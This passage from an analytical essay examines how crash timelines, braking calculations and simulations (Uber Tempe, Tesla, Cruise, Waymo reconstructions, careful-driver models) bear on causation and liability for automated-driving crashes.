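The system predicted where an object would go from its type and its previous positions. Whenever the system changed an object's type, it discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated the pedestrian as if she had just appeared. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It could predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Although she was walking steadily across the road, the system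 did not predict a path across it for her until 1.2 seconds before the car hit her.

Uber had also limited the system's braking to 0.71 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity, although police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than the limit, the system waited for a second to check that the danger was real and to let the operator act. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if doing so would prevent the collision entirely, and not to make an unavoidable one less severe.

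The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off. Uber had set it to shut off whenever the test system was driving, because the Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. The test system reported no faults during the trip, so the braking delay and the discarded positions came from its design. In a lawsuit, evidence like this would support a claim of design defect rather than manufacturing defect.

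The operator looked down towards the console for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and did not look up for five seconds. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had the pedestrian in normal view from 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the car came out of a curve. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The actual margin was probably wider, because a car travelling at 44 mph stops in about 70 feet at 0.92 g, and this one was still about 120 feet away two seconds before the impact.

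The pedestrian broke Arizona law by crossing there, and she had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. She could have seen the car's headlights from 350 feet away. The NTSB could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down. It said only that the drug was "possibly" responsible.

The road's design may have played a part. A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath leading to the place where she crossed, although signs told people to use the crosswalk 380 feet away. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. The NTSB did not count the bricks as a contributing factor, and it could not establish how she had reached the central reservation.

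Uber's and Arizona's contributions began long before the crash. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras could have caught operators using their phones, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission or submit a safety plan before testing a car with a person inside.

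In its final statement, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that nearly always works. The agency traced all three failures to the company's safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

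The statement mentions neither the misclassification nor the delayed braking. The agency reasoned that any system still in development will make such errors, and that Uber should have had better protection against them than one person. That makes sense as safety advice. But someone who read only the statement could conclude that the software had little to do with the crash, while the timeline and the detailed findings show that it played a central part.

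### Mountain View, 2018

Five days after the Tempe crash, Walter Huang was driving a Tesla Model X to work on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating* (2018) reproduces the timeline from the NTSB's preliminary report. Eight seconds before the crash, the Tesla was following another car at about 65 mph. Seven seconds before, it began steering left, out of its lane and into the paved triangle between the main road and an exit. Four seconds before, it was no longer following a car. In the last three seconds it sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph, as cruise control normally does when it detects nothing ahead. Neither Huang nor the car braked or steered away, and the car hit the end of a concrete barrier.

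Investigators had no video of Huang like the footage from Tempe, so they had to infer what he was doing. The car did not detect his hands on the wheel in the last six seconds, though it had detected them for 34 of the last 60. According to Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020), Apple helped investigators recover logs from his phone, and a strategy game had been active during the trip. The NTSB noted that most people hold the phone in both hands to play it. This evidence does not prove that he was looking at the game when the car left its lane, and the NTSB concluded only that the game was "likely" the distraction.

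The car's steering error may have happened before. ABC7 News' *Driver in 2018 fatal Mountain View Tesla crash was playing video game* reports that the line on the left of the lane had faded and that Autopilot followed a bolder line towards the barrier. Huang's family said he had complained that Autopilot steered towards that barrier several times, most recently four days before he died. The NTSB's chairman said that someone who knew this should have been more vigilant there. The criticism is fair, but the complaints also suggest that the car would repeat the error at the same place, which is evidence against the system.

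The end of the barrier should have had a working crash attenuator, a device that collapses on impact to slow a car more gradually. The NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) reports that a Toyota Prius had crushed it eleven days before Huang's crash. The California Highway Patrol attended the Prius crash but did not tell the state transport department, Caltrans, about the damage. Caltrans workers noticed it on 20 March and put out cones and barricades, but the department did not replace the attenuator until 26 March, three days after Huang's crash.

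Caltrans's rules required repairs within a week, so if the Highway Patrol had reported the damage on the night of the Prius crash, the repair would have been due four days before Huang's crash. Caltrans might well have missed that deadline. A damaged attenuator at the same spot had previously gone more than 45 days without repair and gave no protection to a driver who died there in 2015. The missing protection therefore cannot be blamed entirely on the failure to report the damage.

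The Prius crash also gave investigators an unusually good comparison. Its driver hit the same attenuator while it still worked, at more than 75 mph, faster than Huang was going. He survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the lining of his aorta. Data from the two cars confirmed that the forces on him were much lower than those on Huang. The comparison is not exact, because the cars were different types and Huang's was in two further collisions after it hit the barrier. Still, the NTSB concluded that the difference between the two drivers' injuries demonstrated the benefit of a working attenuator.

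The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives a two-part probable cause: Autopilot steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and the driver, Huang, did not respond because he was distracted and relied too much on Autopilot. Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring contributed to the crash. The damaged attenuator contributed only to the severity of Huang's injuries, and the agency attributed its unrepaired state to the Highway Patrol's failure to report the damage and Caltrans's slow repairs.

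Here the software's error is part of the probable cause, but in Tempe the agency left it out of the statement entirely. Yet in both crashes the software failed to handle something on the road, and a distracted person failed to correct it. The distinction between a probable cause and a contributing factor is partly a choice of emphasis, and it would be a mistake to turn it into percentages of responsibility.

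### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a pedestrian suffered three separate harms from two vehicles within twelve seconds. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then started driving again with her underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

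Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to report on its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to do a technical analysis. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.9 before | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal while the robotaxi approaches at about 5.5 mph |
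| 5.3 before | She leaves the robotaxi's lane, by which time it has sped up to about 13.5 mph |
| 4.7 before | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| 0.78 before | She enters the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0.25 before | The robotaxi issues commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
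| 0.23 after | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 after | It stops |
| 1.83 after | It moves off to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 after | It comes to rest |

The Quinn Emanuel report stated that the accident would not have happened "but for" the Nissan's driver. Koopman calls this "narrowly true", and argues that a robotaxi has to cope with other people's mistakes because it will certainly meet them. The Nissan's driver need not be the only but-for cause, however, and the answer may differ for each injury. The way to separate the harms is to ask the but-for question about each one:

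- If the Nissan had stopped for her, she would have suffered none of the three.
- If the robotaxi had begun braking when she entered its lane, Exponent calculated that it would not have touched her. She would still have had the injuries from the Nissan.
- If the robotaxi had stayed where it stopped, it would still have hit her and run her over, but it would not have dragged her.

The Nissan's driver is a but-for cause of everything, including the dragging. The robotaxi's slow braking is a but-for cause of its own impact and of the dragging, and its pulling over is a but-for cause of the dragging alone. Whether the Nissan's driver should also be liable for the dragging depends on foreseeability. People may well expect a pedestrian thrown into the next lane to be hit again, but it is less obvious that they should expect a car to stop on top of her and then drive away.

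The evidence about the robotaxi is strongest for the dragging. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found three errors behind it: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. The car classified the collision as a side impact, and pulling over would have been reasonable after one. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise's remote staff could see and hear the vehicle, but they connected only after it had begun to move.

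The evidence about the robotaxi's first impact is more mixed. Exponent's calculation shows that stopping was physically possible, but not that a careful driver would have stopped. Cruise employees called it unrealistic to expect the system to track a pedestrian through another vehicle's collision. Koopman replies that some human drivers would have reacted as soon as they saw the Nissan hit her. He also points out that the robotaxi sped up while she was in the crosswalk in front of it, although California requires drivers to slow down. If it had slowed, it would probably have been further back when the Nissan threw her into its lane.

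A timeline can separate the three events and give the time and speed of each impact, but a doctor would have to determine which injuries came from the Nissan, which from the robotaxi's wheel and which from the road surface. Scraped skin is easier to attribute to dragging than a broken bone. If doctors cannot tell, a court needs a rule for dividing the damages.

Both reports are also incomplete. Quinn Emanuel acknowledges, in the copy of its report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, that it interviewed Cruise's employees and contractors but not the regulators. The public version of Exponent's analysis omits some details, including which way the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan hit her.

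Cruise's handling of its own video shows that where a timeline ends can affect who appears to have contributed to a crash. The company showed journalists a clip that stopped just before the robotaxi hit the woman. The clip was accurate, but anyone watching it would have concluded that the Nissan was the only vehicle involved. The full 45-second video also showed the robotaxi dragging her. Cruise says it played or tried to play that version for regulators the next day, but connection problems disrupted several of the meetings and its staff did not mention the dragging. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

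### Katy, 2026

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's house in Katy, Texas. The car was on a residential street that ends at a T intersection, and instead of turning, it went straight on at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026).

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from July, confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla classifies as Level 2. But electronic data from the car indicated that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. So his statement was true, but it did not explain the car's speed. An investigator needs the driver's inputs as well as the system's status, because a record that a system was on proves little about what it was doing.

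Tesla had given the same explanation within days. Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla executive, wrote that the car had reached 73 mph and that the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The agency's finding carries more weight because the agency has no stake in the outcome, but it doesn't confirm Tesla's account fully independently if both rely on the same recorded pedal signal.

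The signal also doesn't show why the driver's foot was on the accelerator. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". A driver can press the accelerator while unconscious, by mistaking it for the brake, or to go faster. The searches suggest impatience with the software, but they are weak evidence of what he intended that evening.

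The NTSB's preliminary report gives no probable cause and leaves every aspect of the crash under investigation, so the article goes too far when it also says that the NTSB found the driver, and not the software, to be the cause. The driver faces a manslaughter charge, and the victim's family is suing both him and Tesla, according to KPRC AM 950's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026). The pedal data make the family's claim against Tesla difficult, probably more so than the claim in Benavides, where the accelerator added 17 mph to a speed that Autopilot had already set. The family would have to argue that the car should have resisted full acceleration towards a house, and the timeline does not show whether this would have saved the victim.

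### What a timeline cannot settle

A timeline gives the order of events, but applying the but-for test also requires showing what would have happened if one of them had been different. In these investigations, every such conclusion relied on analysis or assumptions added to the timeline. The NTSB needed braking tests, a study of sight lines and an assumption about where attentive drivers look to conclude that an attentive operator could have avoided the Tempe crash. Exponent had to calculate the robotaxi's stopping distance to conclude that it could have stopped. An opposing expert can accept every entry in the timeline and still dispute those additions.

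A timeline measured in seconds also gives more prominence to people and software than to institutions. The Tempe operator's glance has an exact time, but the last six seconds do not include Uber's decision to remove the second operator or Arizona's decision not to review test plans. Omissions are even easier to miss. Investigators could not have learned from the Tesla's log that a police force had failed to report a broken attenuator. They learned it by asking why the device was still broken and checking years of dispatch and maintenance records.

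The reasons for a person's behaviour are harder still to reconstruct. The NTSB called the Tempe operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which would make the design of the test programme partly responsible for it. But her television show began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, and she had put the phone in place before the drive began. She may have felt able to do that because the car had driven the same route 73 times with her in it, or she may have been someone who would have watched a show at the wheel of an ordinary car. No record of that night could show which.

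## Testing whether a different system would have avoided the crash

Nobody can rerun a real crash with better software, so engineers calculate or simulate what would have happened. In a simple case they need only a distance, a speed and a braking formula, but in a harder one they need a simulator that runs the driving software against a model of the road. Both methods produce a physical counterfactual, a statement of where the vehicles would have gone and how fast. Showing what the driver would have done without the system takes different evidence.

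### The procedure

A sound test has five steps:

1. Name the one thing that changes.
2. List everything that stays the same.
3. Decide how the other people involved would respond.
4. Run the test over the whole range of uncertain inputs.
5. Report a probability.

Each step involves a choice that can decide the answer.

The proposed change to the system has to be specific, because "better software" could mean almost anything. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 75 feet from the pedestrian. It then waited one second, and its braking was limited to 0.71 g. Without the delay, by a rough calculation, the car would still have hit her, but at a little under 20 mph instead of 39. If the system had also been allowed to brake at the 0.92 g that police measured on that road, the car would have needed about 70 feet and might just have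 stopped in time, provided the brakes reached full force immediately. Removing the limit but keeping the delay would have achieved almost nothing. So neither design choice on its own is a but-for cause of the collision, although removing both might have prevented it. A plaintiff who proposes too narrow a change could therefore lose on causation.

The test should hold constant everything the proposed design would not have changed, even facts that help the other side. In Benavides, McGee's speed is one of those facts. He kept pressing the accelerator for 66 seconds after the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake. Starting the calculation from Autopilot's 45 mph limit would roughly halve the braking distance, but that is legitimate only if the proposed design would have kept him from overriding the limit.

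With a different system, other people might also have behaved differently. If the car had braked hard, a driver behind might have run into it, and a pedestrian might have had time to step away. An engineer can assume that these people would have followed their recorded paths, reacted as people typically do, or done nothing. Whether an assumption is cautious depends on who makes it. If nobody else reacts, the better system has to avoid the crash without their help, so a plaintiff who shows that it still would have done so has a stronger case. The same assumption favours a manufacturer who argues that no system could have avoided the crash.

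Speeds, distances, tyre grip and reaction times are all estimates. A single run using the best estimates shows whether a different system would have prevented the crash, but not how easily that answer could change. If the engineer runs many combinations and weights each by how plausible it is, the result is the probability that the different system would have prevented the crash, which a court can compare with one half. Even if the crash still happened, the victim might have survived a lower-speed impact, so the engineer may need one probability for the collision and another for the death or injury.

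### A braking calculation for Card Sound Road

Figures in the order that sent Benavides to trial, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, allow a rough calculation of how far the car was from the Tahoe when it detected the stop sign. Mary Cummings found from the augmented video that the car detected the sign 61 metres ahead. Ryan Harrington, an expert for Tesla, described a track built to match a colleague's reconstruction, with the sign 81.5 feet before the traffic light and the Tahoe about 56 feet beyond the light. On these figures, the Tahoe was about 42 metres past the sign, and about 103 metres from the car when the car detected the sign.

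At 62 mph, or 27.7 metres per second, the car would cover 103 metres in 3.7 seconds. A car's braking distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a reasonable assumption for hard braking on a dry road, it needs about 55 metres to stop. That leaves 48 metres, so the car could travel for about 1.7 seconds before the brakes come on and still stop in time.

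An automatic system that braked as soon as it detected the sign would therefore have stopped the car well short of the Tahoe. A warning would have been less certain to work, because McGee was reaching for his phone. He would have had to notice the sound, sit up, find the hazard and move his foot to the brake. If that took two seconds, the car would still have hit the Tahoe at about 10 metres per second, or 22 mph.

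The result depends heavily on when the car could have detected the need to stop. It may have detected the stop sign before the 61-metre point, which would give it more time. But detecting the sign would not mean it had detected the Tahoe, which the software marked only at about 170 feet (52 metres). The plaintiffs say the radar detected the Tahoe at more than 350 feet (107 metres). The table gives the outcome for each distance, assuming the same braking.

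| Distance from the Tahoe when the car could first respond | Brakes at once | Brakes after 1 second | Brakes after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 m (radar echo, according to the plaintiffs) | Stops | Stops | Hits at 16 mph |
| 103 m (software detects the stop sign) | Stops | Stops | Hits at 22 mph |
| 52 m (software marks the Tahoe) | Hits at 15 mph | Hits at 46 mph | Hits at 62 mph |

The distances are approximate because they come from different experts who worked from different evidence. The impact speed also depends on the assumed braking. If the car starts braking two seconds after the 103-metre point, it hits the Tahoe at about 31 mph if it slows by 6 metres per second every second, and at about 5 mph if it slows by 8.

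These figures help in judging two statements in Judge Bloom's order. She reasoned that a warning or automatic braking, once the car had detected the obstacles, would more likely than not have prevented the collision, and that the plaintiffs needed no further evidence for that inference. The calculation supports her if the car should have responded to the stop sign or the radar echo, particularly by braking, but not if it had no reason to respond until the software marked the Tahoe. The order also includes Alan Moore's more cautious claim that the car or McGee could have avoided the crash or at least hit the Tahoe much more slowly, which holds for every combination in the table except one.

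The slower impacts could have made a large difference to the victims. A moving car's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so at 22 mph the car would have had about an eighth of the energy it had at 62 mph. It would have pushed the Tahoe into Benavides Leon and Angulo much less violently, though only a medical expert could say whether Benavides Leon would have lived.

The car's visual alert came too late, when the car was about 46 metres away and needed 55 metres to stop. Making the alert audible would not have prevented the collision, so the plaintiffs needed a design that acted earlier.

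They also needed a design that would act on what it detected, and the evidence for that was thinner. Moore attributed the lack of a warning or braking to a combination of causes, including the Tahoe's sideways position, the poor light and the car's speed, but he did not say that the automatic braking should have engaged. Florida's consumer-expectation test lets a plaintiff prove a defect without describing an alternative design, but a braking calculation requires one because the result depends on when the alternative would have braked.

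An invented example shows how to turn the calculation into a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 70% chance that a reasonable design would have responded at 103 metres and a 30% chance that it would have responded only at 52. Suppose also that 60% of drivers in McGee's position would brake within 1.7 seconds of an alarm. An automatic brake with a half-second delay would avoid the crash whenever the system responded at 103 metres, so its chance of success is 70%. With an alarm, the driver would also have to brake in time, so the chance is 60% of 70%, or 42%. On these numbers, the plaintiffs would prove causation for the missing brake but not for the missing alarm.

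### Replaying the recorded scene

An engineer can use a formula to calculate a car's braking distance, but not when a particular piece of software would have started braking. If the car's log includes its raw sensor data, the engineer can find that out by running the software on the recording.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses this method to find out whether its car would have crashed if a test driver had not taken over. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), engineers give the software the recorded sensor data and the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the driver took over, then simulate where the car would have gone. They check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. Of 47 contacts that Waymo published from its driving in Arizona, 29 happened only in these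 simulations.

For that work, Waymo used the software version that was running when the driver took over. A lawsuit also needs the original version, because a later one would not show what the car in the crash would have done. A newer version can also perform worse in some situations. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a new release that slowed down in situations where the previous one had passed the other vehicle. The new release had more collisions in simulation.

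The original hardware matters because it determines what the software receives and how quickly it can respond. Cameras differ in range and field of view, and a faster computer may finish the same calculation sooner. When Waymo simulated its own system in a later study, it gave every part of the software a delay near the slow end of the delays it had measured, so that the simulated car would not react faster than a real one.

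The first test should replay the crash with nothing changed. If the original software brakes in the replay but did not brake on the road, something in the replay is missing or wrong, and a replay with modified software would not be reliable either. Even a good replay may not match the crash exactly, because some driving software gives slightly different results each time it runs. An engineer should therefore repeat each test several times and report how much the results vary.

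The test becomes harder once the modified software acts differently from the original. The recording contains only what the sensors recorded along the car's actual path. If the real car held a constant speed and the simulated car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the simulated car is 3.5 metres behind the recorded position after one second and 14 metres behind after two. The recorded images then show the road from a place the simulated car has not reached. If the software keeps making decisions from those images, it is responding to views the simulated car would not have had at that moment.

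Other road users cause the same difficulty. If a simulated Waymo car stops where the real one kept moving, the vehicle behind may appear to drive through it, because that driver had no reason to brake on the day. To avoid this, Waymo simulates the other driver too, so the answer depends partly on how quickly Waymo assumes people react.

A replay is therefore most reliable up to the moment when the car first acts differently. In a case like Benavides, that may be enough. A replay could show when a modified system would first have warned or braked, and engineers could calculate the rest with the braking formula, because the Tahoe was parked and nothing else in the car's path was moving much. In dense traffic, engineers need a full simulator that generates new sensor data as the car's path changes and moves the other vehicles in response. The result then depends more on the simulator, which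 usually belongs to the manufacturer. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company said that neither simulation nor real driving alone could give it enough information to decide with confidence that a system was ready.

### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Engineers can also simulate a different system in a reconstruction of a crash it had no part in. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), all of whom worked for Waymo, did this in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* for fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs its robotaxis.

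The researchers began with all 107 fatal crashes recorded there from 2008 to 2017 and obtained usable records for 91. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and any crash-recorder data. The firm did not know the client was Waymo or what the reconstructions were for. After leaving out heavy vehicles, motorcycles, roads with limits above 45 mph and places Waymo's maps did not cover, the researchers had 72 crashes. They replaced one vehicle at a time with a simulated Waymo car, which gave 91 tests.

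Putting the Waymo car in the original driver's place without adjusting the timing would have produced misleading results. Suppose the original driver was going 20 mph over the limit when another car turned across the road. The Waymo car keeps to the limit, so it would arrive later and miss the other car by luck. To prevent this, the researchers worked out where the two vehicles would have collided if neither had reacted. They then started the Waymo car early enough, and far enough away, to reach that point at the same moment while driving normally. The other vehicle followed its path without trying to avoid a crash.

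Aligning the vehicles also matters for lawsuits, because courts do not treat the time a driver set out as a legal cause. It separates the effect of how the system drives from the effect of when it happens to arrive. Alignment is unnecessary when the obstacle is stationary, as the Tahoe was.

The results depended on which vehicle the Waymo car replaced:

| Vehicle replaced | Tests | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
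|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected move began the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one that had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In most of the first-row crashes, a person had run a red light, turned without a safe gap or drifted out of the lane. A system that reliably follows the rules of the road will not do those things, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks, and the second row is a better test of skill. The Waymo car avoided 32 crashes in that row, 20 without any emergency manoeuvre and 12 by braking or steering hard. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which it could do little to prevent.

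The four less severe crashes all involved a vehicle turning left across the Waymo car's path. In one, the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%, and the impact speed from 39 mph to 13. In another, which involved a motorcyclist, the risk fell only from 48% to 37%. Waymo's public summary, *Replaying real life* (2021), combined these with the avoided crashes and reported that the system had avoided or mitigated 100% of crashes, except those in which another vehicle struck the Waymo car from behind. That figure is accurate but less informative than the 82% of responding cases in which the crash did not happen.

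Waymo wrote the driving software, built the simulator and chose which crashes to include. Using an outside firm that did not know the purpose reduces one source of bias, but nobody outside Waymo could rerun the simulations from the published paper. The simulated car also had no hardware or software faults, although a lawsuit may be about such a fault. The study includes only crashes that human drivers had, so it cannot measure crashes that a human driver would never have caused, such as when Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

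The researchers ran each case five times, because parts of the software behave differently from run to run, and reported the worst result. Where they did not know when a traffic light had turned amber, they tried different timings in half-second steps and again used the worst result. But they used only one reconstruction of each crash, although the quality of the police evidence varied. The 82% is therefore the share of crashes avoided under the best estimate of what happened. A court considering one crash would need the probability that the system would have avoided that crash, and the 82% is not that probability.

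### Comparing the system with an attentive human

Avoiding a crash that killed someone may be a low standard, because the original driver may have been drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A better comparison is a sober driver who is watching the road. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026; first released by Waymo in 2022) compares Waymo's system with a computer model of such a driver, using the same Chandler crashes. The model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict".

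NIEON's reaction time depends on its estimate of how quickly the evidence of danger builds up, because people respond faster to an obvious danger than to one that develops gradually. It uses data from real crashes and near-crashes to predict when a person would act, counting from the moment something unexpected begins. It then brakes increasingly hard, slowing by up to 8.3 metres per second every second, and can also swerve left or right.

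Only 16 crashes were suitable for the comparison, because the Waymo car had to be in a situation that required an emergency manoeuvre.

| | Waymo's system | NIEON model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in estimated serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The Waymo system had a lower estimated injury risk than the model of an attentive driver in all 16 cases. But it prevented only two more crashes than the model did, which is too few to show how often it would outperform an attentive person in other crashes. The model also prevented most of these deadly crashes, which supports the view that the original driver's inattention or impairment often mattered.

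NIEON is only partly a model of a human driver. As Scanlon and colleagues explain, it starts with the Waymo car's speed and position from before the conflict and models human reactions only after the conflict begins. The model therefore benefits if the Waymo car had already slowed down for a junction, and is at a disadvantage if the car had been driving too fast. A manufacturer could then argue that an attentive human would also have crashed, even though a careful human would never have approached so quickly. NIEON could not test Koopman's criticism that Cruise's robotaxi sped up with a pedestrian in the crosswalk, because that criticism also concerns how the car drove before the conflict.

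The model also uses one estimated response time for each situation. In the Card Sound Road example, a driver who took 1.6 seconds would have stopped and one who took 1.8 would not. A single response time would give a firm answer, but a range would show that the case was close.

Regulators use similar models. UN Regulation 157 sets a standard based on a "careful and competent" driver, and several computer models put that standard into numbers. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) examines whether the models used in European approval rules behave like careful people. None of the three researchers worked for a manufacturer. The accuracy of these models matters in court because if a model brakes later than a careful person would, it will make avoidable crashes look unavoidable.

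### Testing fault with generated crashes

Recent research applies the same comparison to large numbers of simulated crashes. Engineers have long used programs that search for ways to make a driving system crash in simulation. But some of those crashes are unavoidable, such as when another car swerves into the system's path at the last moment, so they give no evidence of whether the system is at fault.

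*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a program that looks for crashes a careful driver would have avoided. It trains a simulated vehicle to endanger the driving system while moving in physically realistic ways. After each crash, the researchers replace the system with a model of a careful driver. If the model avoids the collision, they attribute the crash to the system.

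The researchers repeated the check with three models of a careful driver, which differ in how hard and how soon the driver brakes. On city streets, they attributed 88.7% of the crashes to the system under their main model, 79.7% under a Japanese model and 97.1% under a third. All three models avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and none avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether the system was at fault depended on the model. An expert witness who used only one model would not reveal that disagreement.

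The models did worse at roundabouts, where the main model avoided only 57.5% of the crashes. They mostly avoid collisions by braking, but conflicts at roundabouts often come from the side, so steering may be the better response. The low figure may reflect a weakness of the reference driver as much as the difficulty of the situation. The check also replaces the whole driving system at once, so it can show that the system did worse than a careful person, but not which part of its design was responsible. To identify that part, a plaintiff would still have to change one part at a time.

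How the other vehicle behaves also affects fault. Real drivers tend to brake harder as a collision approaches. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that two earlier programs, LD-scene and STRIVE, instead made the other vehicle speed up into the car under test. Xiao and colleagues found that careful-driver models could rarely avoid STRIVE's crashes. The newer program, CrashSim, gives the other driver reaction times and braking taken from real crashes, so a system that fails its tests has failed against a more believable driver. *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tran, Riviere and colleagues, 2026) defines mathematically which starting conditions make a collision avoidable, so that testers can leave out unavoidable collisions.

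Methods for testing software in general could eventually help with individual lawsuits. *CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses AI models that read text and images to turn crash reports into simulations. The paper draws on 32,640 NHTSA reports, each with a written account and a sketch of the scene, and evaluates the method on 150 of them. The program works out the road layout and each vehicle's movements, then searches for speeds and positions that reproduce the crash described. It also judges who was at fault, and checks that judgment by generating a version of the crash in which that person behaves differently.

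A program that simulates a crash from a written report could make counterfactual tests affordable in cases too small to justify a full reconstruction. But the program chooses values, such as speed and braking time, that make the vehicles collide, and many sets of values may fit the same report. "Failed to stop" could describe a car that was going 35 mph and braked late, or one that was going 50 mph and braked early. Earlier braking by the software might have prevented the first crash but not the second. Before a court relied on such a simulation, an expert would have to run all the versions that fit the evidence and report in how many the better system avoided the crash.

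## Proving that the system's design changed what the driver did

Engineers can calculate where McGee's car would have gone if it had braked by itself. But two of the three flaws alleged in Benavides could have contributed to the crash only by affecting how McGee drove. If Autopilot had refused to engage on Card Sound Road, or had locked him out for a week, he would still have been driving the same car, with the same phone, at a speed he chose. The plaintiffs had to show that he would then have watched the road. This is a behavioural counterfactual, a claim about what a person would have done if the system had been different.

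People look at their phones in every kind of car, so it is hard to prove that a system's design led a driver to do it. Before the trial, Tesla said that a distracted driver had caused the crash, "like so many unfortunate accidents since cellphones were invented", according to Fortune (2025). The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore accepted that drivers without Autopilot run the same stop sign and crash at the same intersection. Those crashes don't show how likely McGee was to run the stop sign without Autopilot.

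That likelihood combines the chance that McGee would have dropped his phone and reached for it with the chance that he would then have stayed down long enough to miss the intersection. Autopilot may have had little effect on the first and a large effect on the second. In an ordinary car, a driver who looks at the floor for several seconds starts to drift, which usually makes him look up. Card Sound Road has curves, unpaved shoulders and drop-offs. Autopilot's steering kept the car in its lane, so McGee had no such prompt. Suppose there was a 60% chance that he would have reached for the phone in any car, and a 50% chance that he would then have stayed down too long without the steering. The chance of the same crash without Autopilot would be 30%, and the plaintiffs would have proved their case.

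Those numbers are invented, but they show how little some of the experts' concessions settle. Mary Cummings's admission that she could not know whether McGee would have been holding his phone concerns only the first chance. Moore's most damaging answer, which Tesla quoted, concerns both. He said he would be "reaching" into "hypotheticals and possibilities" if he guessed what McGee would have done without Autopilot.

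### What the driver's log showed

The plaintiffs' best evidence about McGee himself came from his car's log. According to the June 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Moore used the log to describe three months of driving. McGee commuted 100 miles from Boca Raton two or three times a week and used Autopilot for 84% to 91% of his driving time. He received an inattention warning about every ten miles and had 23 strikeouts, roughly one per commute. On average, he had Autopilot running again 2.5 minutes after a strikeout. He had already received five audible warnings on the last drive.

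Judge Bloom found it reasonable to infer from this that McGee was more distracted when using Autopilot, because without it he would have had to keep his hands on the wheel or risk leaving his lane. The inference is plausible, but the log cannot confirm it. The car counted strikeouts only while Autopilot was steering, so there is no count from his manual driving to compare. The log would look the same whether Autopilot made McGee less careful or he was already careless when he bought the car.

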